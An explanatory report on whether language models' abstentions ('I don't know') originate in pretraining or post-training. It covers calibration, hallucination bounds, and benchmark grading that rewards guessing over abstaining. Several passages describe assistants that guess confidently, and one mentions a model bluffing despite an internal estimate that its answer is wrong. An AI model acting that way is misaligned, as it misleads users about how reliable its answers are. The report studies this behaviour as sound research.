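# Where language models' "I don't know" comes from: pretraining or post-training

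## What "I don't know" consists of and how models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece, and an assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to respond to people's requests. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, a little-known engineering prize, in 2010, an assistant may correctly name Sugeno, wrongly name Kazuo Tanaka, or reply "I don't know". The wrong name is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. "I don't know" is an abstention, a response that withholds a definite answer. Abstention could come from either stage of training, because the web text on which a model first trains includes people saying that they don't know things, and developers then train the model on examples and rewards of their own choosing.

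### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Most developers keep the text they use private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of a model family with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It also released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

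Their pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs another 13.6%, and code and mathematics most of the rest. The team saved question-and-answer pairs and chat transcripts for later stages. The mix still differs from the raw web, because a classifier scored the pages for quality. The team trained the classifier to favour text resembling ELI5 (plain-language explanations from Reddit) and WildChat (logs of people talking to ChatGPT), so it plausibly favours pages that explain something over pages that leave questions unanswered.

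After this process, and before any training as an assistant, the model is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is the question about the award, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing a quiz.

Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and the final training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any such phase, typically on more specialised data (code, mathematics, text in the form of instructions) mixed with general web text. Olmo 3's midtraining covers 100 billion tokens, about a fifth of them question-and-answer or instruction data. Other assistants wrote much of that data. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and a Qwen 2.5 model wrote reading-comprehension questions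 about Wikipedia passages. The mix also contains examples from Tülu 3, a dataset the institute built to train an earlier assistant.

Olmo 3 Base has already trained on assistant data, so if it admits ignorance, it may not have learned this from the web. This makes it harder to trace "I don't know" to its source. Few developers publish enough for anyone to check how much assistant data their own base models have trained on.

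Everything after this is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, had about 2.27 million such examples, a third of them from one mathematics set. Under half a percent (10,227 prompts) came from CoCoNot, a collection about when an assistant should not comply with a request, which Olmo's developers classify as safety data. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses, so Olmo also learns to copy what those models do when they lack an answer.

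Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model is trained on their choices to predict what people prefer, and the assistant is then trained to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a second model. Ettinger and colleagues used DPO on 200,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Think. Instead of asking people to judge, they took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model about fifty times smaller. Training on such pairs reinforces admitting ignorance only to the extent that the larger model does it more often, or at better moments, than the smaller one.

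The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the response is right. Olmo's roughly 100,000 prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with another model as judge when a program can't check the response. If the reward depends only on correctness, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. All of post-training took about nine days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, compared with 47 for the earlier stages, but it produced much of what makes the model behave as an assistant.

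### An estimate, a policy and some words

Suppose the assistant says "I don't know" about the 2010 award, and is right to do so. The network needs an internal estimate of how likely any name it produces is to be right, which in this case is low. It also needs a policy that turns a low estimate into declining instead of guessing, and it has to put that decision into words. In calibrated abstention, the estimate and the policy work together so that the model abstains when its chance of being right is below the level the situation calls for, and otherwise answers.

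Research on decisions in humans and animals separates the estimate of confidence from the policy for acting on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) applied the same separation to language models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, gave each four options, and recorded the probability the model gave its choice. Then they asked again with a fifth option, to decline. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. Its confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would decline much better than did the question's difficulty, its subject or how easily a search could find the answer. According to the fitted curve, the model was equally likely to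 answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

That 77% reflects a policy that depends on the prompt as much as on the model. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one) and added that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Llama 3.1 70B could decline in the same way but did so only 4% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B barely changed its behavior when the researchers told it to decline below a stated level of confidence. When they had another model paraphrase the instruction twenty ways, the best paraphrase led Gemma to decline every question at a stated level of 100%. A paraphrase adds no information about who won which award, so it presumably changed Gemma's policy and not its knowledge.

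The two parts seem to be connected. When the researchers pushed Gemma's internal activity along a direction that separated confident from unconfident trials, its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% down to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to abstain. But the researchers sorted the trials partly by the probability Gemma gave to declining, so the direction may also reflect some of the decision itself.

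A model's wording can differ from both. In these trials, a model declined by printing the digit 5, without saying it didn't know. Models can also express doubt without declining, and *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found reasoning models that voice doubt in their working and then give a definite answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that token probabilities, confidence stated in words and behaviour such as hedging are not interchangeable, because a model can be accurate about itself in one and badly wrong in another.

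Kumaran and colleagues tested only models that were already assistants, so their results don't show which stage of training produced the estimate. The parts probably have different origins. Pretraining teaches a base model to assign probabilities to its continuations, which makes token probability, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, the only confidence signal that exists by construction. The policy is harder to learn from pretraining, which rewards matching the text of a page even when its writer doesn't know something the network does. Someone on a forum, for example, may write "no idea" about a fact that the network has learned from a hundred other pages. An SFT example or a reward can tie the admission to the network's own knowledge. But pretraining might do some of that too, if the subjects on which people say they don't know are mostly obscure ones on which the network is also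 weak. The words "I don't know" are common in web text, while the courteous paragraph in which an assistant explains what it can't confirm looks more like something it learned in post-training.

### Not knowing, not knowable, not allowed

Assistants decline to answer for several reasons, and studies often count them together. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query, and groups the reasons for it into those based on the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The query may be ambiguous or incomplete, or its answer may be something no person or machine could know. The model may lack the knowledge, as with the award. Or an answer may be unsafe, invade someone's privacy or present a machine as having personal opinions.

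Their formal version gives each ground a score between 0 and 1. For a query x and a candidate response y, a(x) measures how answerable the query is, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its response, and h measures how well the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a function M combines the scores, and Wen and colleagues leave the choice of M to the system's designer. For a question like the one about the award, c is the internal estimate and M contains the policy.

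The different grounds for saying "I don't know" call for different abilities. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a user whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. Anyone can see from the text alone that the dog's weight is missing. A model could learn to spot such gaps, or to recognise questions about the distant future by their form, without estimating what it knows. The award question, however, has an answer and reads exactly like a question the model could answer, so only the model's own state could indicate that it should decline. Good performance on unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell what it doesn't know.

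Statisticians make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the input and can't be removed by further learning, and epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieval or further training when it is epistemic. This is sensible advice for developers, but an assistant with no search tool can't look things up or train itself further in the middle of a conversation, so "I don't know" is the honest response to a gap in its knowledge.

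A safety refusal need not reflect ignorance, since a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may have the recipe in its weights. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore separate refusals on grounds of policy or safety from questions that have no definite answer. Training data often mix the two, as Olmo's classification of CoCoNot suggests. The wording of responses also blurs the distinction. Of the five kinds of abstaining expression that Wen and colleagues list, only one cites a lack of knowledge or certainty. The others are stating an inability to assist, disputing the question, offering several perspectives without choosing, and answering cautiously with a disclaimer. A count of "I can't help with that" responses will therefore include many that are unrelated to ignorance.

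### Calibration, and why it is not abstention

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are right. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin B by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

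The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still never say "I don't know". Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 30%, and gets 54 of the 60 and 12 of the 40 right. Its accuracy matches its confidence in both groups, so its ECE is zero, but it has answered every question, with 66 right and 34 wrong. If it instead abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 40, with no change in its knowledge or calibration. Whether this is an improvement depends on the scoring. Counting only right answers favors the model that never abstains, 66 to 54, so a benchmark scored this way can reward guessing. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones favors the model that abstains, 48 to 32.

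The threshold makes the model abstain on 40 questions, 12 of which it would have got right. This is over-abstention. No other threshold would recover those 12 correct answers without also bringing back the 28 errors, because the estimate is 30% for all 40 questions. Telling the 12 from the 28 would take a better estimate.

Calibration is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for deciding when to abstain. A model that reports 66% on all 100 questions is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which ones to answer. Suppose instead that the model reports 99% on the 60 questions and 80% on the 40. Its ECE is now about 0.25, which is bad, yet a threshold of 90% gives the same 54, 6 and 40 as before. An abstention policy needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. GPT-4o largely met this requirement despite poor calibration. Kumaran and colleagues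 had to flatten its raw probabilities considerably to match its accuracy, but this did not change the ranking of the answers, and a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. So a finding that some stage of training damages calibration does not by itself show that the stage destroyed the estimate.

The common measure of abstention is abstention recall, which Kirichenko and colleagues define as the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Wen and colleagues' formula also counts wrong answers to ordinary questions against the model. If the 40 low-confidence questions are the ones calling for abstention, the model with the 50% threshold scores 100% by Kirichenko and colleagues' definition and 87% (40 out of 46) by Wen and colleagues'. Recall means little without a figure for over-abstention, because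 a model that declines every question scores 100% by both definitions.

### Three answers and what they predict

Wen and colleagues surveyed methods for improving abstention and found many papers on fine-tuning and prompting but none on pretraining. This leaves little research on how much of the behaviour is already present after pretraining. One could take three main positions on that question.

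One view is that the behaviour is mainly inherited from pretraining, which supplies the model's estimate of whether it can answer correctly, the words "I don't know", and the habit of using them when the estimate is low. If so, a base model in a question-and-answer setting should sometimes decline, and do so more often on questions it would get wrong. Fine-tuning should change how often and how politely the model abstains, but have little effect on which questions it abstains on. Some selective abstention should survive even when no fine-tuning example contains "I don't know". The internal link from low confidence to declining should already be present in the last checkpoint before assistant training. A test of this needs a carefully designed prompt, since a few sample questions with "I don't know" among the answers may be enough to teach the base model when to abstain.

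The opposite position is that post-training teaches the behaviour. If so, a base model should rarely admit ignorance, or should do so at moments that have little to do with what it knows. The fine-tuned model should start abstaining when the developer adds examples of abstention or rewards for it, and abstain less when the developer removes them. It may also decline questions that resemble the training examples in topic or phrasing, whether or not it could answer them. Inside the network, a usable signal of not knowing should be missing or faint in the base model and develop during post-training.

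An intermediate view is that post-training teaches a model when to say "I don't know", using an estimate from pretraining of whether its answer is right. On this view, a base model's confidence should distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but the model should answer either way, much like the model with 66 right and 34 wrong. Fine-tuning would only have to connect the existing estimate to the model's answers, so a modest number of examples should be enough, and the result should carry over to subjects the examples didn't cover. Later training could also break the connection and leave the estimate intact, so an assistant that bluffs may still have an internal estimate that its answer is wrong. The same estimate should be readable inside the network before and after post-training, but its effect on the answer should differ.

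## What the theory of next-word prediction and grading predicts

Pretraining has a precise objective, so one can work out mathematically how a base model that meets it should respond to a question it can't answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and concluded that the model should often make something up. They also argued that guessing survives post-training because most tests of assistants reward it over admitting ignorance. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with an experiment on four assistants.

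### Generating a text and judging one

The argument considers a finite set of plausible texts, excluding gibberish, divided into valid texts (V) and errors (E). It counts "I don't know" as valid and assumes that everything in the pretraining text is valid too. A language model assigns each text a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E, which is how often a text sampled from the model is an error.

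Kalai and colleagues compare generating texts with judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the items in their imagined test come from the same source as the pretraining text, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can act as the judge if one accepts the texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejects the others. The share of items that this judge gets wrong is err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 of the *Nature* version, which is Corollary 1 in the preprint, connects the two:

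$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The ratio |V|/|E| is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a special sense, as the gap between how often the model generates texts that the judge accepts and how often such texts occur in the source of the training data.

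The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. If the judge rejects valid texts, then real text often falls among the texts it rejects, and a model with a small δ must generate texts from that group about as often. The group contains at most |V| valid texts, each with probability 1/|E| or less, so they can take up at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability. The rest of the group's probability has to go to errors.

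The bound can be tight, as a small example shows. Suppose that the source covers the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the model's training sample includes only 80 of them. There are 100 valid sentences and 36,400 errors. The model gives 1% to each of the 80 birthdays in its sample. It has no information about the other 20, so it spreads 1% per person evenly over 365 dates. Each of those sentences gets 1/36,500, just under the threshold. The judge accepts the 80 familiar sentences and rejects everything else, including 20 true sentences that make up 10% of the test. The accepted sentences account for 80% of what the model generates and 80% of the source, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

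### Facts that appear once

In this example the error rate is almost exactly the share of birthdays missing from the training sample. Nobody can count what a real corpus leaves out, but a method devised by Alan Turing estimates it from what the corpus contains. The share of observations that occur exactly once is close to the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

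Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already used this estimate to put a lower bound on hallucination. The bound covers arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model's hallucination rate on these is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. They found no statistical reason for errors about facts that recur in the data or follow a rule, as arithmetic does. They assumed that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and acknowledged that a model might make fewer errors about people with predictable eating habits.

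Their version had no questions and no abstentions. In a footnote they remark that a model is unlikely to break off and admit it has no idea if its training data contains no such retractions, which leaves open what would happen if the data did contain them. The later papers fill this gap. In Theorem 3 of the *Nature* version, the training data consists of N examples, each a question c with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N. With 99% probability,

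$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where E<sub>c</sub> is the set of wrong answers to question c. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, the base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is an approximation that depends on having a lot of data. For birthdays the second term takes off about half a percentage point. The third takes off nearly 12 points if there are a million examples, and another half a point if there are a billion. The theorem also includes a converse: some calibrated model makes hardly any more errors than this, so one couldn't prove a much higher bound for facts of this kind.

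The result fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in the data. It fits less well with the invented book and article references that models are notorious for. Most publications appear in several places (a CV, a publisher's page, other papers), so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, and that a network may also store titles much less reliably than a database. This is reasonable, but it means that one can use the singleton rate only to estimate the lowest hallucination rate one should expect from a model, not the actual rate.

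In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it and are small enough to control. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. A rise this gradual is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

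They also fine-tuned four small neural language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, but the same repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Miscalibration therefore allows a lower hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, so this wasn't a fully independent check. The training data was all films and biographies, so the experiments are relevant to the 2023 theorem but not to its extension to "I don't know".

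### When the training text admits ignorance

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would not abstain properly just because the web contained no falsehoods and plenty of people admitting ignorance. Their theorem assumes that the text has no errors, and it holds however often "I don't know" appears as an answer.

The example of the 100 people shows why this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that when someone asks for a birthday, writers give it half the time and say "I don't know" the other half. The model has seen answers for 80 people. If it reproduces the text faithfully, it will say "I don't know" half the time for the 20 unfamiliar people and make up a date the other half, so about 10% of its replies will be errors. It will also say "I don't know" half the time for the 80 people whose birthdays it knows. The model has learned how often writers abstain, which is unrelated to which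 birthdays are missing from its training data.

To avoid the errors, the model would have to abstain every time on the 20 unfamiliar people, twice as often as the writers do. Next-word prediction penalises this heavily, because the loss on each text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "I don't know" and the writer does state a birthday, the model has given that text a probability near zero, so the loss is very large. Spreading some probability over dates adds much less loss, even though nearly all of the dates are wrong.

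Abstentions in the text still reduce errors. In the example, they cut the error rate from 20% to 10%. The singleton rate falls as well, because abstentions count towards N but never as singletons. The theorem also allows the abstention rate to differ between questions. If people mostly say "I don't know" about obscure subjects, a base model will abstain more on those subjects, which could look very much like awareness of its own ignorance. The theory doesn't cover whether people write that way, so finding out would require studying web text.

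The argument also applies when developers put assistant dialogues into midtraining, as Olmo 3's did, because the version of the theorem that includes questions already treats the training data as a set of ideal dialogues. A model trained on another assistant's replies would learn how often that assistant abstains, and on what sort of question, but the two may have different gaps in knowledge.

### Why a good assistant should be "poorly calibrated"

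According to Kalai and colleagues, aligned models shouldn't hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". Here δ measures calibration, and it is small when a model generates the texts it assigns high probability about as often as they occur in the training source. δ doesn't measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the claim isn't a defence of overconfidence.

Suppose the model in the last example learns to abstain every time on the 20 unfamiliar people and otherwise stays the same. It now makes no errors. But for those people it puts all of its probability on "I don't know", while the source puts half there, so δ is 10% and the theorem no longer requires any errors. In their lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) consider the extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which never hallucinates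 but has a δ close to 1. A small δ doesn't show that a model is good either, since a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Pretraining should make δ small. If a model generates its likely texts too rarely, multiplying all of their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1, would lower the loss. The loss falls at a rate of exactly δ, so a network flexible enough to make this adjustment shouldn't finish pretraining with a large δ.

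Calibrated abstention depends on the model's chance of being right, not on training frequencies. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call a closely related property behavioral calibration and present it as a goal. A model could have perfect behavioral calibration and still have a large δ. If post-training harms calibration as measured by δ, some of that harm is therefore what we would expect to see when a model learns to abstain. As evidence for the trade-off, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which show that the base model is better calibrated. But those charts come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala, who had used them earlier, acknowledge that this isn't the kind of calibration in their theorem.

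The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in an assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system built from a question-and-answer database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce the rate to zero.

### Why grading rewards a guess

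The second argument is about why post-training hasn't done so. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The grader must accept some answer to each question, so at least one answer has some chance of being right and therefore an expected score above zero. Abstaining is never optimal under this kind of grading, even if the best guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

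Penalising errors changes this. In the earlier 100-question example, the model that always answered won on plain accuracy, 66 to 54, but lost, 32 to 48, with one point off for each error. More generally, if an error costs L points and an answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$q - L(1-q)$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when q is greater than

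$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, the threshold t is zero and the model should always answer. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for 75%.) In the 100-question example, the model should answer the 40 questions with a 30% chance of success only if the penalty is less than about 0.43 points. If the penalty is more than 9, it shouldn't answer even the 60 questions with a 90% chance. Giving t points for "I don't know" instead of penalizing errors creates the same incentives, so a threshold of 75% means three-quarters of a point for abstaining.

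Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance would probably get a 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair reply containing factual errors would probably get.

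Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that guesses more. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%, so it ranked lower on accuracy despite giving far fewer wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions dropped to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

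These figures also suggest that whatever GPT-5-mini had been using to decide when to abstain was a useful guide to which questions it would get wrong. When it was free to decline, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. The instruction changed its abstention policy almost completely, making it answer another 62% or so of the test, but its accuracy on the whole test rose by less than 6 points. It was therefore right on only about 9% of the extra questions, assuming its other answers stayed much the same.

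### Four assistants with stated scoring rules

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, which tells the model in the prompt how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA, to see whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a simple technique for reducing hallucination. In this technique, the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

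The table gives average scores per question, first without the technique and then with it.

| Assistant | No rule stated, errors cost 0 | No rule stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
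| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On plain accuracy with no stated rule, the technique lowers all four assistants' scores, although it also reduces their errors. With stated rules, it raises all four scores. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. When errors carry no penalty, abstaining can't raise a score, so they replaced the technique with one in which the assistant picks the better of its two answers. The second column also shows that a penalty favours the original technique even when nobody tells the assistant about it. The penalty is therefore the main reason abstaining improves scores. Stating the rule also lets an assistant adjust, guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when they do.

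The assistants abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 50%, 75% and 90%, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the technique, so they would have done better by declining every question. At those penalties, they either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on a low estimate, and the scores alone don't show which.

### What the argument leaves open

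The proof about grading describes what an ideal test-taker would do, but models aren't trained directly on leaderboard scores. Grading could still affect real assistants if developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, but neither paper measures it. The case study changed the prompts given to finished assistants and didn't train any models. Experiments that penalise errors during reinforcement learning come closer to testing whether grading shapes how assistants behave.

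The case study's results also show that benchmark scoring alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains. The four developers face much the same benchmarks, but the scores with no stated rule imply that Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so Anthropic had released a model whose abstaining lowered its score on the usual measure by 9 points.

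One objection is that better models with access to web search will make abstention unnecessary. Kalai and colleagues reply that search sometimes finds nothing, some questions have no available answer, and the usual grading still rewards a guess in both cases. Another objection is that people who use assistants rarely state a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede this in the *Nature* version and accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model that follows a stated threshold of 75% may still have no sensible threshold of its own. The scheme also leaves out much of what people do when they are unsure, such as hedging or giving a less specific answer.

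Most of the simplifications in the pretraining argument make the model's task easier, so removing them should raise the error rate. Real text, for example, contains falsehoods and many different wordings of the same fact. But the assumption that facts are independent makes the task harder, because a model can often use related facts to narrow down an answer, and then it makes fewer errors than the singleton rate implies.

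A more important limitation for this report's question is that the bound applies only to replies sampled at the model's own probabilities. Suppose that writers give a birthday 90% of the time and say "I don't know" 10% of the time. For a familiar person, the base model's most probable reply is the correct date, at 90%. For an unfamiliar person, each date gets about 0.25%, so the most probable reply is "I don't know", at 10%. Always taking the most probable reply would then give perfect abstention from pretraining alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because always taking the top reply amounts to using a different, poorly calibrated model. It probably wouldn't work so neatly in practice. People who don't know an answer mostly don't reply at all, and a network picks its reply one token at a time, so it could start on a date even when "I don't know" is the most probable full reply. Still,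 the theory doesn't rule out that a base model might abstain usefully.

The theory also predicts little about the internal estimate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the grading argument and adds that models lack mechanisms for estimating what they don't know. Kalai and colleagues' proofs don't require models to lack such mechanisms, and the claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's choice of questions or with the confidence that Kumaran and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. The judge in Theorem 1 fails because it can't pick out the one true birthday from 365 candidates. Noticing that no candidate stands out is much easier. In the birthday example, the model concentrates its probability on one date for a familiar person and spreads it evenly across dates for an unfamiliar one, so its probabilities already separate the people it knows about from those it doesn't.

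Kalai and Vempala also regard findings that models can detect their own hallucinations as consistent with their theorem, because even an ideal model optimized to predict text would make things up. This fits, but doesn't establish, the intermediate view that pretraining supplies an estimate and post-training puts it to use. The birthday example assumes one fixed way of writing each date, but a real network divides its probability among many phrasings of the same answer. A flat distribution may therefore reflect the range of possible wordings rather than a lack of knowledge. A separate theory of semantic calibration and direct measurements address whether base models are calibrated about the meaning of an answer.

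## Confidence before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) avoided the problem of varied wordings by listing the possible answers and having the model pick a letter. They tested four of the company's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

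The models were much less accurate and less well calibrated when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above". Even with five examples in the prompt, the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Like "I don't know", "none of the above" requires the model to reject every specific answer on offer, though the two responses don't mean the same thing. A model can be good at choosing between George Washington and Barack Obama and still be poor at recognizing when neither is right.

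### Asking a model about its own answers

To measure P(True), the researchers let the model answer a question freely, then show it the question and its own answer. They ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false and record the probability the model assigns to (A). The wording of the answer matters much less here, because the model responds to this second question with a single letter.

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding examples helped mainly by improving calibration, rather than by better separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the model could already tell them apart to some extent and needed the examples to learn what scale to use. On short-answer tasks, the model also did better when it saw several of its own attempts at a question before judging one. Across trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical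 word problems and programming, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

P(IK) is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it knows the answer. A base model has no output for this, so Kadavath and colleagues added one and trained it. They sampled 30 answers from the model for each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If, for example, 20 of the 30 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the whole network to predict the label from the question alone.

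The table shows how well the result carried over to new tasks. Each figure is an AUROC, the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither version trained on the word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
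| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone gave the model some ability to recognise which arithmetic and programming problems it could solve, and this ability transferred better in larger models. But the model's confidence was often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. On story completion, for example, it gave nearly everything a low P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came first.

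P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is for anyone rather than what this model knows. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had trained on different text. A's P(IK) averaged 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. On the same two sets, B's averages were 41% and 48%. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right, but the differences were small, so P(IK) probably reflects general difficulty to a large extent.

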